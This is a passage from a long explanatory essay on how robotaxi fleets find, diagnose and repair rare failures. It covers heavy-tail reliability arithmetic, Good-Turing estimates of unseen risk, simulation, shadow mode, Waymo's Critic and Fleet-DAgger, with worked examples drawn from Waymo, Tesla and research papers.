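These research systems learned to drive mainly in CARLA, whose graphics are not very realistic. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the percentages apply to real roads, and a robotaxi company has far more data and more safeguards. The experiment is better evidence of how such systems fail than of rates on real roads. Detecting an obstacle and reacting to it are separate skills, and a network that learns one well may not learn the other.

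People also meet unfamiliar situations, and Koopman describes how they cope. A driver may not know what something ahead is, but notices that it is odd and slows down. Halving the speed doubles the time available to think and cuts the braking distance to about a quarter. The driver can then reason about what is going on. For example, a driver who has had no lessons on flooded roads can still work out that water of unknown depth could stall the engine. Liu and Feng point out that most people learn to drive with less than 100 hours of practice, so it must be possible to drive competently without millions of examples.

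A car programmed to slow down for anything unusual needs a reliable measure of what is unusual, which an overconfident network lacks. If the threshold is too sensitive, a robotaxi will stop for odd shadows, block traffic and risk being hit from behind.

### Networks trained to reason

Some developers are trying to give the software more of this human ability. They start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on a huge number of images and texts, and teach it to drive. Its training data may include descriptions of floods even if no car in the fleet has encountered one. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 writes a short chain of causal reasoning before it chooses a path, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is stepping out. On difficult cases, its planned paths were up to 12% more accurate than those of a similar model that produced only the path. In simulation, it left the road 35%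 less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA also ran it in a real car in city traffic, where it took 99 milliseconds to respond.

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the reasoning was responsible for such gains. The researchers took 20,000 clips of difficult situations, each 20 seconds long, from the robotaxi developer Motional's records in several American cities. An AI model picked out candidates, and human experts confirmed about 82% of them. The clips came with explanations of where everything was, why the driver acted as they did, and what might have happened if they had acted differently. The researchers then trained the same network on the same clips with and without the explanations.

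The explanations raised the network's planning score from 65 to 73 out of 100. The score penalises collisions and leaving the road, and rewards similarity to what the human driver did. The network did not need to reason while driving to get this benefit. A version that wrote out its reasoning before each decision scored 70.2, slightly below the 70.9 of a comparable version that did not, and took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 100 feet in 1.7 seconds. NVIDIA's reasoning model takes 99 milliseconds, which is fast enough, so the delay is probably less of an obstacle than the lack of any gain from reasoning while driving.

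Huang and colleagues also tested a later NVIDIA model, Alpamayo-1.5, on their clips without further training. It scored 50, the lowest of all the models they tested. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the others had been trained on Motional's data, and differences in cameras or driving style may explain part of the gap. Still, a model designed for rare situations should ideally handle another company's, and this one did worse than ordinary networks trained on similar clips.

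The test also can't show whether a small error would grow into a crash as other drivers react, because the other vehicles in it repeat their recorded movements whatever the network plans.

### Simulating events before they happen

Engineers can create dangerous events in simulation instead of waiting for them. One approach trains a second program, the adversary, to make the traffic difficult. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes a method called ADV-0, in which the adversary generates several plausible paths for another vehicle and favours those that would give the driving software the most trouble. The driving software trains against these paths, and then the adversary searches for the software's new weaknesses. A limit on how far the adversary may depart from normal traffic stops it from simply ramming the car.

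In ordinary recorded traffic, software trained against the adversary crashed in 15.9% of simulated drives, compared with 20.9% for software trained only on the recordings. The researchers also replayed real recordings of especially dangerous moments in the simulator, and near misses fell from about 90% of those scenes to 63%. The improvement is substantial, and it carried over to dangerous scenes that the adversary had not generated. But a 15.9% crash rate is far too high for a commercial taxi, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much the method would help software that is already very good. The adversary also controls only how other vehicles move, so it can't generate hazards such as floods.

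Engineers can get more variety by rebuilding real places in simulation. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos from 17 American cities into simulated roadworks and used 2,201 of them to test several planners, the part of the software that chooses the car's path. Each planner received the exact positions of surrounding objects. Planners that had learned from ordinary driving scored between 18 and 33 out of 100. One that followed hand-written rules scored 53, and a learned planner with rule-based safety checks did best with 57.5. Rules evidently help in situations the training data doesn't cover, but even the best planner often failed to move into temporary lanes marked by cones and barriers.

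Some simulators are themselves neural networks. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which builds on a Google DeepMind model that learned from a large and varied collection of videos. An engineer can type a description, and the simulator generates what the car's cameras and lidar would record. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street. The simulator can also change the weather in a recorded drive, or show what might have happened if the car had acted differently. This could considerably reduce the curse of rarity, since engineers can easily generate many examples of a rare situation. However, Waymo's announcement contains no measurements of how much the simulator improves the cars' driving.

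Learned simulators also make errors. Zeng and Dong's survey, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), found that these simulators can drift away from reality over long sequences and produce things that make no physical sense. Zeng and Dong also warn that more realistic images do not necessarily lead to safer driving. For example, simulated water might look perfect but not slow the car or lift its wheels as real water would.

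A failure rate measured in simulation is an average over the situations the simulator generates. If those situations leave out some kind of danger, more simulated miles will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. For this reason, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that testing in simulation can underestimate the risk on real roads.

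Waymo's trouble with floods shows how much a simulated event can differ from a real one. The simulated flood in its February announcement was in a suburban cul-de-sac, with furniture floating in the water. On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a Texas road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, slowed down and drove in. According to the recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the cars might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be impassable. The software could therefore detect the danger and still choose the wrong response, much as TransFuser++ did at the blocked road. A simulated cul-de-sac, where any car would move slowly, might never have exposed the problem. Waymo has not published which floods it used in training, so the incident does not show that the simulator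 failed.

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, sent all of them an interim update and tightened its weather limits while it worked on a full remedy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). On 18 November it paused its San Francisco service because several cars could not get through flooded streets and were holding up traffic (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). If those cars stopped before reaching the water, they did better than the car in Texas, but a human driver could have turned round and taken another street.

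## The arithmetic of fixing failures one at a time

Suppose a company notices every failure the first time it happens and then corrects it perfectly in every car. No real company manages this, but if one did, five of the six premises of the fleet-learning argument would hold. The remaining premise is that there are few enough failure types left that removing them one by one makes a difference. Whether that is true depends on how many types there are and how often each one occurs.

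Let rᵢ be the rate of failure type i, in failures per mile. The chance that this type has not yet occurred after the fleet has driven T miles is e^(−rᵢT), by the same reasoning as in the RAND calculation. If the type has occurred, engineers have removed it and it adds nothing to the failure rate. If it hasn't, it still has its full rate. On average it therefore adds rᵢ × e^(−rᵢT), and the fleet's failure rate is the sum over all types:

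expected failure rate after T miles = r₁e^(−r₁T) + r₂e^(−r₂T) + …

A type of failure that occurs on average once per million miles has about one chance in 22,000 of not appearing in 10 million miles of driving, while one that occurs once per 10 billion miles has a 99.9% chance of not appearing.

### Two fleets that start out equal

In the NASA workshop talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compared two cases that both begin with one unsafe surprise per million miles. The first has 100 failure types, and the second has 100,000, each a thousand times rarer than those in the first.

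| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each type | one per 100 million miles | one per 100 billion miles |
| Failure rate at the start | one per million miles | one per million miles |
| Types removed after a billion miles | almost certainly all 100 | about 995 |
| Failure rate after a billion miles | one per 22 billion miles | one per 1.01 million miles |
| Miles needed to halve the starting rate | 69 million | 69 billion |

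In the second case, engineers make ten times as many repairs, all of them perfect, and the cars become 1% more reliable. At Waymo's current pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, halving the failure rate would take four months in the first case and almost 350 years in the second.

A real fleet probably has both common and rare types of failure. Suppose 50 common types account for half of the starting failure rate, and 50,000 rarer types account for the other half. The failure rate would nearly halve in the first 300 million miles, then almost stop falling. After a billion miles, the fleet would still fail once every 2 million miles, and nearly every failure would be of a type new to its engineers. Anyone who had extended the early trend would have wrongly expected excellent cars within a few years.

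Koopman calls this limit the heavy-tail ceiling and argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that it could prevent a company from reaching acceptable safety if it only drives its cars and fixes the failures that occur. The cars would also need to recognise unexpected situations and stay safe in them, which is difficult for an overconfident network.

### The worst case for a given number of types

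Nobody knows the rates of failure types that have not occurred yet. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives a limit that needs only the number of types, N.

A common type does a lot of damage while it lasts, but the fleet soon meets it and engineers remove it. A very rare type probably remains, but adds little to the failure rate. The worst type lies somewhere between them. To find it, treat the rate r as a variable in r × e^(−rT) and look for the peak, where the slope is zero:

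e^(−rT) − rT × e^(−rT) = 0, which gives r = 1/T

At that rate, the type adds 1/(eT) to the expected failure rate, where e is about 2.718. No type can add more than this, whatever its rate, so N types together can't add more than N times as much:

expected failure rate after T miles ≤ N/(eT)

With 100 types, the limit after a billion miles is one failure per 27 million miles. Koopman's first fleet does far better because its types are ten times as common as the worst rate, so almost all of them have already occurred. With 100,000 types, the limit is one failure per 27,000 miles, which is useless for a fleet that started at one failure per million miles. The limit falls below that starting rate only after about 37 billion miles.

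Bishop and Bloomfield assumed that repairing one type of failure does not affect the others, that the rates stay constant, and that engineers correct each fault the first time it causes a failure. If a type must occur d times before they correct it, the limit is d times as high. Under the original assumptions, the limit is usually too pessimistic because real faults differ widely in how often they cause failures. If their rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the true failure rate is about a quarter of the limit. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, gives a less pessimistic limit for faults whose rates differ widely.

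The 1996 paper also compares the limit with field records from telephone switching equipment. The average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times as long as the predicted minimum. But it fell again after long use, apparently because operators were installing switches at new sites, where different patterns of use triggered faults that had never caused trouble. A robotaxi company faces a similar problem when it opens in a new city.

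### Estimating the types nobody has seen

A company doesn't know N either, but it can use its own records to estimate how much risk remains. The method is named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. It estimates the total probability of everything absent from a sample, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the missing mass.

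The idea is that types seen exactly once are evidence of others not seen at all. If nobody repairs anything, the chance that a type of rate r occurs exactly once in T miles is rT × e^(−rT). Adding this up over all types gives the expected number seen once, and it is exactly T times the sum at the start of this section. So:

failure rate from unseen types ≈ number of types seen exactly once / T

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates the share of failures that will be of new types, rather than their rate, by dividing the number of types seen once by the total number of observations. If Koopman's second fleet recorded 1,000 failures in a billion miles, about 990 would be of types it had seen only once, so the next failure would have about a 99% chance of being of a new type. In the first fleet, each type would have occurred about ten times, and almost none would have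 occurred only once.

The company could tell the two cases apart well before a billion miles. After 100 million miles, each fleet would have had about 100 failures. About 37 types of failure would have occurred exactly once in the first fleet, and nearly 100 in the second.

However, the method depends on counting repeated failures, which good repairs prevent. A company that fixes its cars would have to keep counting the situations that used to make them fail, perhaps by running new recordings through the old software.

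The answer also depends on what the company counts as one type. Pal and colleagues tried their method on data from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. Dividing the data by activity gave 14 states. Adding sensor tilt made 44, and adding movement intensity made 78. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples each. Likewise, an engineer who separates missed stop signs by day or night and by whether the sign was upright or tilted will find more types seen only once than an engineer who files them all under one heading. For this purpose, two failures belong to the same type if one repair corrects both, and engineers may not know whether it does until they try it.

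### How a heavy tail slows the decline

Failure types with a wide range of rates need a more general calculation. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a simple learner that memorises everything it sees and makes mistakes only on new items. Its expected error after n examples is the sum of θᵢ × (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ, where θᵢ is how often item i appears. For rare items, this is almost the same as the sum for the fleet.

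If there are m equally common items, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−n/m). In many real collections, the items are not equally common. Word frequencies, for example, roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^(1+α). When α is small, frequencies fall slowly down the list, so the distribution has a heavy tail. Hutter showed that under a Zipf distribution the error falls only as n^(−α/(1+α)). The table applies this result to a fleet that removes each failure type the first time it occurs.

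| α | Tenth most common type, compared with the most common | Reduction in failures from ten times the miles | Miles needed for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/100 as common | 68% | 100 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1/32 as common | 54% | 1,000 times as many |
| 0.1 | 1/13 as common | 19% | 100 billion times as many |

The decline slows because, at any moment, most of the remaining failures come from types that occur about once in the distance the fleet has driven so far. Engineers have already removed the more common types, and much rarer ones hardly ever occur. As the fleet drives further, the remaining failures come from rarer and rarer types, and a heavy tail has many of them.

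Hutter did not study driving, so none of these values of α is an estimate for cars. But even with α = 1, each of Karpathy's nines would take a hundred times as many miles as the one before. If the fleet grew only tenfold in the time it took to gain one nine, the next would take longer.

### Repeats while the update is on its way

So far, every repair has been instant. In practice, the other cars usually keep driving while engineers prepare the update. The number of repeats to expect is:

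expected repeats = failure rate × fleet miles per week × weeks until every car has the update

Suppose a type of failure occurs once per 5 million miles, a fleet drives 3 million miles a week, and an update takes eight weeks to reach every car. The fleet drives 24 million miles in that time, so the failure should recur about five times. At Waymo's pace of about 3.8 million miles a week, it would recur about six times.

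In a fleet ten times larger, the first failure would come after little more than a day on average, compared with 12 days in the example fleet. But with the same eight-week delay, the failure would recur 48 times instead of five. To keep the number at five, engineers would have to update every car in less than six days, or the company would have to take cars off the road. The risk per mile is no higher in the larger fleet, but the total harm is ten times as great.

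Delay matters most for the more common types of failure. A type that occurs once per 100 billion miles would almost certainly not repeat in eight weeks, even in the larger fleet. A faster update process therefore helps with the failures that one-by-one repair already handles well, but does almost nothing about rare ones.

### Replies to the pessimistic case

The 100,000 types in Koopman's second case may not need 100,000 repairs. If each repair removed the type that had failed and 999 related ones, the second case would become equivalent to the first, and a billion miles would be enough. If each repair removed 100 types in all, the failure rate after a billion miles would be about one per 2.7 million miles, a modest improvement.

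Broad repairs have some theoretical support. Hutter's learner memorises items one at a time, but *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) also considers data built from a set of shared rules. A network that has learned a rule can apply it to combinations it has never seen. In one version of this model, the error barely changes until the network has enough examples to infer the rules, and then drops quickly. If driving is like this, progress could speed up even after a long slow period.

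Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes several attempts to get this kind of breadth. The company has replaced many specialised programs with fewer, larger networks. It also uses a vision-language model to interpret scenes far outside the usual training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash.

Waymo accepts that it can't find every edge case on the road, so it also looks for them in simulation, where it drives tens of billions of miles. If those miles counted as much as road miles, they would soon make a difference even in Koopman's second case. But engineers can use them to fix only the types of failure that the simulator produces. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) compare this to the "pesticide paradox" in software testing. When engineers correct a program until it passes a set of tests, they remove only the bugs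 those tests can find.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, argues that fixing one problem in a self-driving car would not fix the others. Its example is a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new problem. The essay puts the number of possible problems at 100⁶, or a trillion. The number of different groups of six is actually about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to repair one at a time.

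One commenter replied that having many possible failures does not make them likely. The failures people saw were simpler, such as software that mistook a woman walking with a bicycle for a woman riding one. The commenter is right that the count alone proves little, since a billion types of failure would be almost harmless if together they occurred once in a trillion miles.

A stronger reply is that a heavy tail limits how fast the failure rate falls, not how high it starts. Koopman's second fleet stays at about one unsafe surprise per million miles. If one in 1,000 of those surprises hurt someone, the fleet would injure someone about once per billion miles, hundreds of times less often than human drivers do, even if it learned nothing. If one in ten killed someone, the fleet would be about nine times as deadly as human drivers and would stay that way for centuries at Waymo's pace. So the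 share of failures that cause harm can matter more than the number of failure types.

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) uses this share to make the best case for fixing faults after they appear. If engineers fix each fault across the fleet before it can recur, N faults cause at most N failures in total, however far the fleet travels. The expected number of accidents is then at most N times the chance that a failure causes one.

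Bishop's example is an aircraft system with one dangerous fault. Engineers have a one in ten chance of correcting it after each failure, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. If the airlines ground the aircraft during each repair attempt, the expected totals over the fleet's lifetime are ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If they keep flying and each attempt takes three months, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles, to 0.021. Bishop concedes that early passengers might face more risk than later ones.

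The example depends on conditions that robotaxis may not meet. Bishop can assume a single dangerous fault because makers of aircraft systems test and analyse the software thoroughly before its first flight. Aircraft also have pilots and backup systems, which is why so few failures end in an accident. A robotaxi has backup systems but no pilot, and the number of dangerous faults in a large neural network is much harder to estimate.

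The remaining reply is that a big enough fleet can drive enough miles to find and fix rare failures even when their distribution has a heavy tail. Tesla owners drove about 6 million miles with Full Self-Driving in 2021 and 4.25 billion in 2025, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). Amar Ujala reported that the total had passed 18 billion by late November 2026 and that the latest billion had taken little more than three weeks. At that pace, a fleet like Koopman's second one would take just over four years, instead of almost 350, to drive the 69 billion miles it needs to halve its failure rate.

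To achieve this, its engineers would have to make about 50,000 separate repairs. At first they would face around 45 new failures a day, nearly all of different types. And if the fleet drives ten times as far each week, its cars encounter ten times as many surprises. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, cited Koopman's point as one reason to doubt that companies could solve the problem through sheer quantity of data.

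Tesla's miles are also supervised. Waymo argues from its own experience that nothing substitutes for driving with nobody in the car, because human supervisors can unconsciously smooth over unusual situations. Waymo has an interest in this argument, since it has far more driverless miles than Tesla. Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari could not establish whether that figure included supervised miles (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

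### Musk's 10 billion miles

In January 2026 Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has a "super long tail of complexity", according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). He had previously mentioned 6 billion. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) treats the new number as a moved goalpost, but TeslaMagz's *Elon Musk sets new data target for Tesla unsupervised self‑driving* describes the old one as a threshold for broad regulatory approval, a different milestone from safe unsupervised driving.

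Bishop and Bloomfield's limit guarantees an expected death rate no higher than the human one after 10 billion miles with perfect repairs only if the software starts with at most about 300 failure types that lead to a death when they occur. For injuries, the number is about 20,000. The cars might still be safe enough with more types than this if most of them were either common enough to have occurred already or extremely rare. But in Koopman's second case, 10 billion miles would improve the failure rate only from one per million miles to one per 1.1 million.

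Musk was writing about training data, not repairs, and a network can learn from a drive in which nothing went wrong. This makes the estimate more plausible if the network generalises well, but also hard to check, because it depends on how much the network learns from each mile, which a mileage counter doesn't measure. The miles also aren't equally useful. Amar Ujala reports that only about 40% of the 18 billion were in cities, and that the total covers several years of different software versions.

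Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles in the spring of 2026, but customers still have to supervise their cars. On 3 December, when the fleet had driven more than 18 billion miles, Musk told shareholders that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth the following year (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). Koopman wrote in 2026 that catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if anyone can do it at all.

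## From one car's failure to a change in every car

The arithmetic so far depends on engineers noticing every failure and knowing how to correct it. They first have to find each one among millions of miles of uneventful driving, then work out what caused it and write new software to fix the problem. They can release the update only if it passes the company's tests.

Karpathy, while at Tesla, called the company's version of this process a "data engine". CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how engineers build a set of training data, train a network on it, put the network into cars and watch for mistakes. They then add the mistakes to the training data and start again.

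### Noticing that something went wrong

Some failures are hard to miss. A car crashes, or stops in traffic and requests remote assistance. A police officer issues a citation, or a passenger complains. In each case the company knows which recording to look at.

Emergency stops are another clear signal. BMW sells a Level 3 system, and its *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a team that analyses every emergency stop in the fleet, around the clock. If stops cluster unexpectedly on one stretch of road, the company switches the system off there.

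Most mistakes are less obvious, and a large fleet records far more than people could watch. Codecompass00's blog post *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability* describes small programs called trigger classifiers that run in Tesla's cars alongside the main network. Each one scores how closely a scene matches something engineers want more examples of. When the score passes a threshold, the car uploads the clip for people to review and label. This works for situations that engineers already know are difficult, but not for failures they haven't thought of.

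Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an AI system called the Critic, which goes through the fleet's driving logs and flags poor driving, including unsafe or illegal manoeuvres, rough braking and clumsy turns. Waymo combines the results with feedback from riders and residents.

Waymo uses a Critic so that the driving software does not evaluate its own driving. But Waymo adapts both from the same large model, so they may share some blind spots. If that model mistakes a road worker's stop sign for one in storage, the Critic may not flag the error when a car drives past it. Unlike the driving software, though, the Critic can also use the log's record of what happened next.

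### Shadow mode

Shadow mode tests software in real traffic without letting it control the car. While a human drives, the software receives the car's camera images and computes what it would have done. Tesla told the California Department of Motor Vehicles in a letter that it was doing this in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars. Automotive Testing Technology International reproduced the letter, which covers the year to December 2017.

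A program can check some of the results without human help. Karpathy gave Tesla's investors the example of a network that predicts whether a car in the next lane is about to cut in. A few seconds later, another program checks whether the car did. Each wrong prediction is a useful training example, with the car's actual behavior as the correct answer.

According to a report in the AI newsletter Dynamically Typed on a 2021 talk by Karpathy, Tesla put the data for one new system through seven rounds of shadow mode. The final dataset contained six billion labelled objects in a million ten-second clips. That is only about 2,800 hours of driving, so most of the work was choosing and labelling the clips.

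Decisions are harder to check than predictions. If the software would have changed lanes and the driver didn't, either may have been wrong, or both choices may have been fine. Shadow mode also can't show what would have happened if the car had followed the software's choices. The software might have drifted towards the kerb, but the next image still comes from a car that a human is keeping in the middle of the lane.

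A driverless taxi has no human driver to compare the software with. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human driving, but its driverless miles now far outnumber the recorded human ones. It could run new software in shadow mode while the current version drives, but the two might agree and both be wrong. A robotaxi company therefore depends more on something like the Critic.

### Failures that leave no trace

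These methods might all miss the earlier example of the robotaxi that drove past a road worker's stop sign. If the worker doesn't complain and the Critic also misreads the sign, the recording will look like any other uneventful drive. A near miss can also go unnoticed if the pedestrian jumps out of the way in time, and shadow mode won't reveal a software mistake if the human driver makes the same one.

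The Good-Turing estimate of unseen risk also leaves out any type of failure that the company can't detect, because that type never enters the count, however often it occurs.

### From a recording to a cause

Engineers can replay a failure in simulation, but the result may be misleading if the other vehicles only repeat their recorded movements. If the new software brakes earlier than the old one did, the car behind may drive through it in the replay. In closed-loop simulation, the other road users react to the car's new behavior. One example from Waymo begins with a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle, then switches to generated camera and lidar images as the Waymo car moves out of its path.

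The research tool *ROCAS* (2024) automates much of the diagnosis. It replays an accident in a simulator, changing the behaviour of other road users and features of the map to find which of them triggered the crash. It then identifies the first part of the software to deviate, and changes the system's settings until it finds the faulty setting.

The researchers tried this on Baidu's Apollo software and a research system called LAV, both built from separate modules. They counted a diagnosis as correct if the tool found the faulty setting they already knew was responsible. A flaw spread across millions of learned parameters would probably be much harder to locate.

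Even after engineers find the cause of one event, they may not know which other events have the same cause. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe the roadworks, such as whether it was dark or raining. Any combination of them might have been needed for the software to fail, so about a million descriptions of the type of failure fit this one event.

Simulation can make the search much shorter. Engineers change one feature at a time, and if the failure disappears, that feature was necessary. Twenty extra runs are enough if the software fails only when all the necessary features are present together. But if darkness and a half-hidden sign are each enough to cause the failure, and the original event had both, the car would still fail after engineers removed either one. They could wrongly conclude that neither matters. They could also leave the decisive feature off their list.

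For this reason, engineers also look for similar events in the fleet's recordings. Arrow's *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained* gives the example of a bicycle mounted on a car, which confused Tesla's network. Tesla had its fleet search for other scenes with a bicycle on or near a car. People sorted the results into bicycles not mounted on a car, bicycles on the back of a car, bicycles on the roof, and scenes with no bicycle. Tesla retrained the network on the labelled scenes and sent it out again in shadow mode.

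The labels help the network learn when a bicycle is a separate road user and when it is part of another vehicle's load. But a search for bicycles would not find other objects that might confuse the network for the same reason, such as a wheelchair or a canoe on a roof rack.

### Retraining, rules and map corrections

Once engineers have a diagnosis, they can retrain the network. Waymo takes an event that the Critic has flagged, generates better ways of handling it and trains the driving software on those. It also trains the software in simulation, using rewards and penalties. The company then tests the new version in the simulator and uses the Critic to verify the fix. A flaw that the Critic can't recognise could therefore be missed both when Waymo looks for failures and when it checks the fix.

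Engineers can add a new rule or priority without retraining. For example, they might specify that a stop sign in a worker's hand overrides a green light. Such a rule could go in the separate safety layer that Waymo's cars use to check every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. It would help prevent a bad decision only if the car had recognised the worker and the sign.

Map corrections are narrower still. If the map shows an open lane where the city has built a kerb, correcting it helps every car that uses that street but doesn't help cars that meet a new kerb elsewhere. Waymo updates its maps continuously but treats them as only one source of information, partly so that the car's computer can focus on anything new, such as a temporary stop sign.

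The quickest repairs therefore tend to cover the fewest situations. Retraining might teach the network about hand-held signs in general, but engineers have to test it to find out what it has learned, because they can't tell from the new parameters.

### One network or several modules

Faults may be harder to remove from a single end-to-end network than from a system of separate modules. In a modular system, engineers can look at the list of objects that one program passes to the next. If a stop sign is missing from the list, they can retrain the program that detects signs without changing the planner. A single network doesn't have to produce such a list, and the parameters it uses to recognize stop signs may also affect how it follows lanes or passes cyclists.

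This is a hypothesis, and *ROCAS* doesn't test it because neither system it studied was a single network. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. But he was describing Waymo's own attempts, which may not match those of rivals such as Tesla and Wayve, and he did not compare how hard different systems are to repair. Axios also notes that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with Waymo's long head start.

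Waymo found that a system made of many specialised modules becomes impossible to maintain as it grows. If engineers have tuned a planner to make up for a detector's mistakes, improving the detector could make the car drive worse. An end-to-end network might learn the right response from a corrected drive even if nobody establishes why the network failed.

Many real designs fall in between. In the Tesla system that Karpathy described in 2021, one shared network did the basic image processing and passed the result to separate branches for different tasks. Engineers could improve several branches in parallel, then retrain the shared part together. Waymo trains its system end to end but has it produce an explicit description of objects and roads that other programs can check.

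### Interactive Fleet Learning

Most companies describe their learning loops only in outline. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, set out a complete one, which they call Interactive Fleet Learning. A fleet of N robots works on the same kind of task with the same control software. A much smaller number of human supervisors, M, help the robots remotely, and every robot benefits from the help that any of them receives. At each moment, the system goes through these steps:

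1. It gives every robot a priority score, based on the robot's situation and the current software.
2. It keeps supervisors with the robots they are already helping until a minimum time has passed, so that they don't jump back and forth.
3. It sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor has nothing to do.
4. The supervisor steers the robot or, if it has fallen over or become stuck, resets it.
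5. The system adds each situation, along with the action the supervisor chose, to a shared data set. It retrains the software on all the data so far, and every robot uses the result.

The data set leaves out resets because picking up a fallen robot gets it working again but does not show the fleet what it should have done to stay upright. The useful lessons come from help that arrives before the robot falls.

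The researchers' own priority score, called C.U.R., ranks stuck robots first, then robots whose software is uncertain, and then robots that a separate network predicts are likely to get stuck soon. The system can measure uncertainty by training several networks on different parts of the data and seeing how much their answers differ. At the beginning, however, supervisors leave stuck robots where they are, because they can teach more by steering the others.

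Hoque and colleagues judge each method by its return on human effort:

return on human effort = (M / N) × tasks completed / (1 + human time)

Human time is measured in hundreds of time steps. Suppose ten supervisors help 100 robots for a total of 20,000 steps, and the robots complete 2,000 tasks. The return is 0.1 × 2,000 / 201, or about 1. If the robots then complete another 2,000 tasks with 5,000 more steps of help, the return rises to about 1.6. A rising return means that the robots are improving faster than they are using up their supervisors' time.

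The main experiment used 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors over 10,000 steps on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, and handling a cube with a four-fingered hand. The supervisors were programs that had already mastered the tasks. C.U.R. completed each task more times than the other methods did, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high.

Another method received about as much supervision as C.U.R. used, but all of it in advance, as extra training examples. It did worse, which suggests that help is more useful when it goes to robots in difficulty. The comparison isn't perfect, because that method's software also stopped learning once the robots started work.

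C.U.R. had a smaller advantage with the cube, and its robots needed more resets than those using other methods. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the task was too hard for robots working alone, so resetting them promptly only gave them more chances to drop the cube.

They also tried the method on four real robot arms that pushed blocks to a target, with two people supervising. C.U.R. was again the best, but only by a small margin. Risk was harder to estimate from camera images. People also chose different actions that were equally good, which made the software look uncertain when it did not need help.

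Hoque and colleagues name Waymo and Zoox among the companies whose fleets call on remote humans, but the robots in their study were not driving. Their model assumes that supervisors understand each situation perfectly and can switch between robots instantly. It also updates the software continually, whereas a robotaxi company has to test each version before release. A company also could not leave stuck cars in the road while staff concentrated on more instructive ones.

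The algorithm also has a weakness that matters for cars. A robot gets help if it is stuck, uncertain or apparently at risk. If all the networks confidently agree on the wrong action, nobody corrects it, and the fleet doesn't learn from the mistake until it causes a failure.

### New cars and new cities

A company can send a repair to all of its cars, but the repair may work better in some than in others. If a newer model has its cameras in different places, a stop sign looks different in its images, and a network trained on images from the older cars may need new examples. Alpamayo-1.5's poor score on another company's recordings, described earlier, suggests how much such differences can affect performance, although differences in driving style may also have lowered the score.

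Cities also differ in their signs, road layouts and traffic laws. A better understanding of hand-held stop signs should be useful anywhere, but a map correction in Phoenix doesn't help in Miami. Waymo doesn't assume that improvements will carry over. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes 12 criteria that the company applies before it opens in a new area, introduces a new vehicle or makes a significant software update. The company can still start from what its other cars have learned.

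### What other companies learn

Fleet learning works only within one company. When Waymo corrects a mistake, Tesla and Zoox cars drive as they did before, even if their software has the same weakness.

Some weaknesses seem to be common across developers. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless systems about "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other emergency services, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA told every developer about the problem, but each still had to find its own examples and make its own repair.

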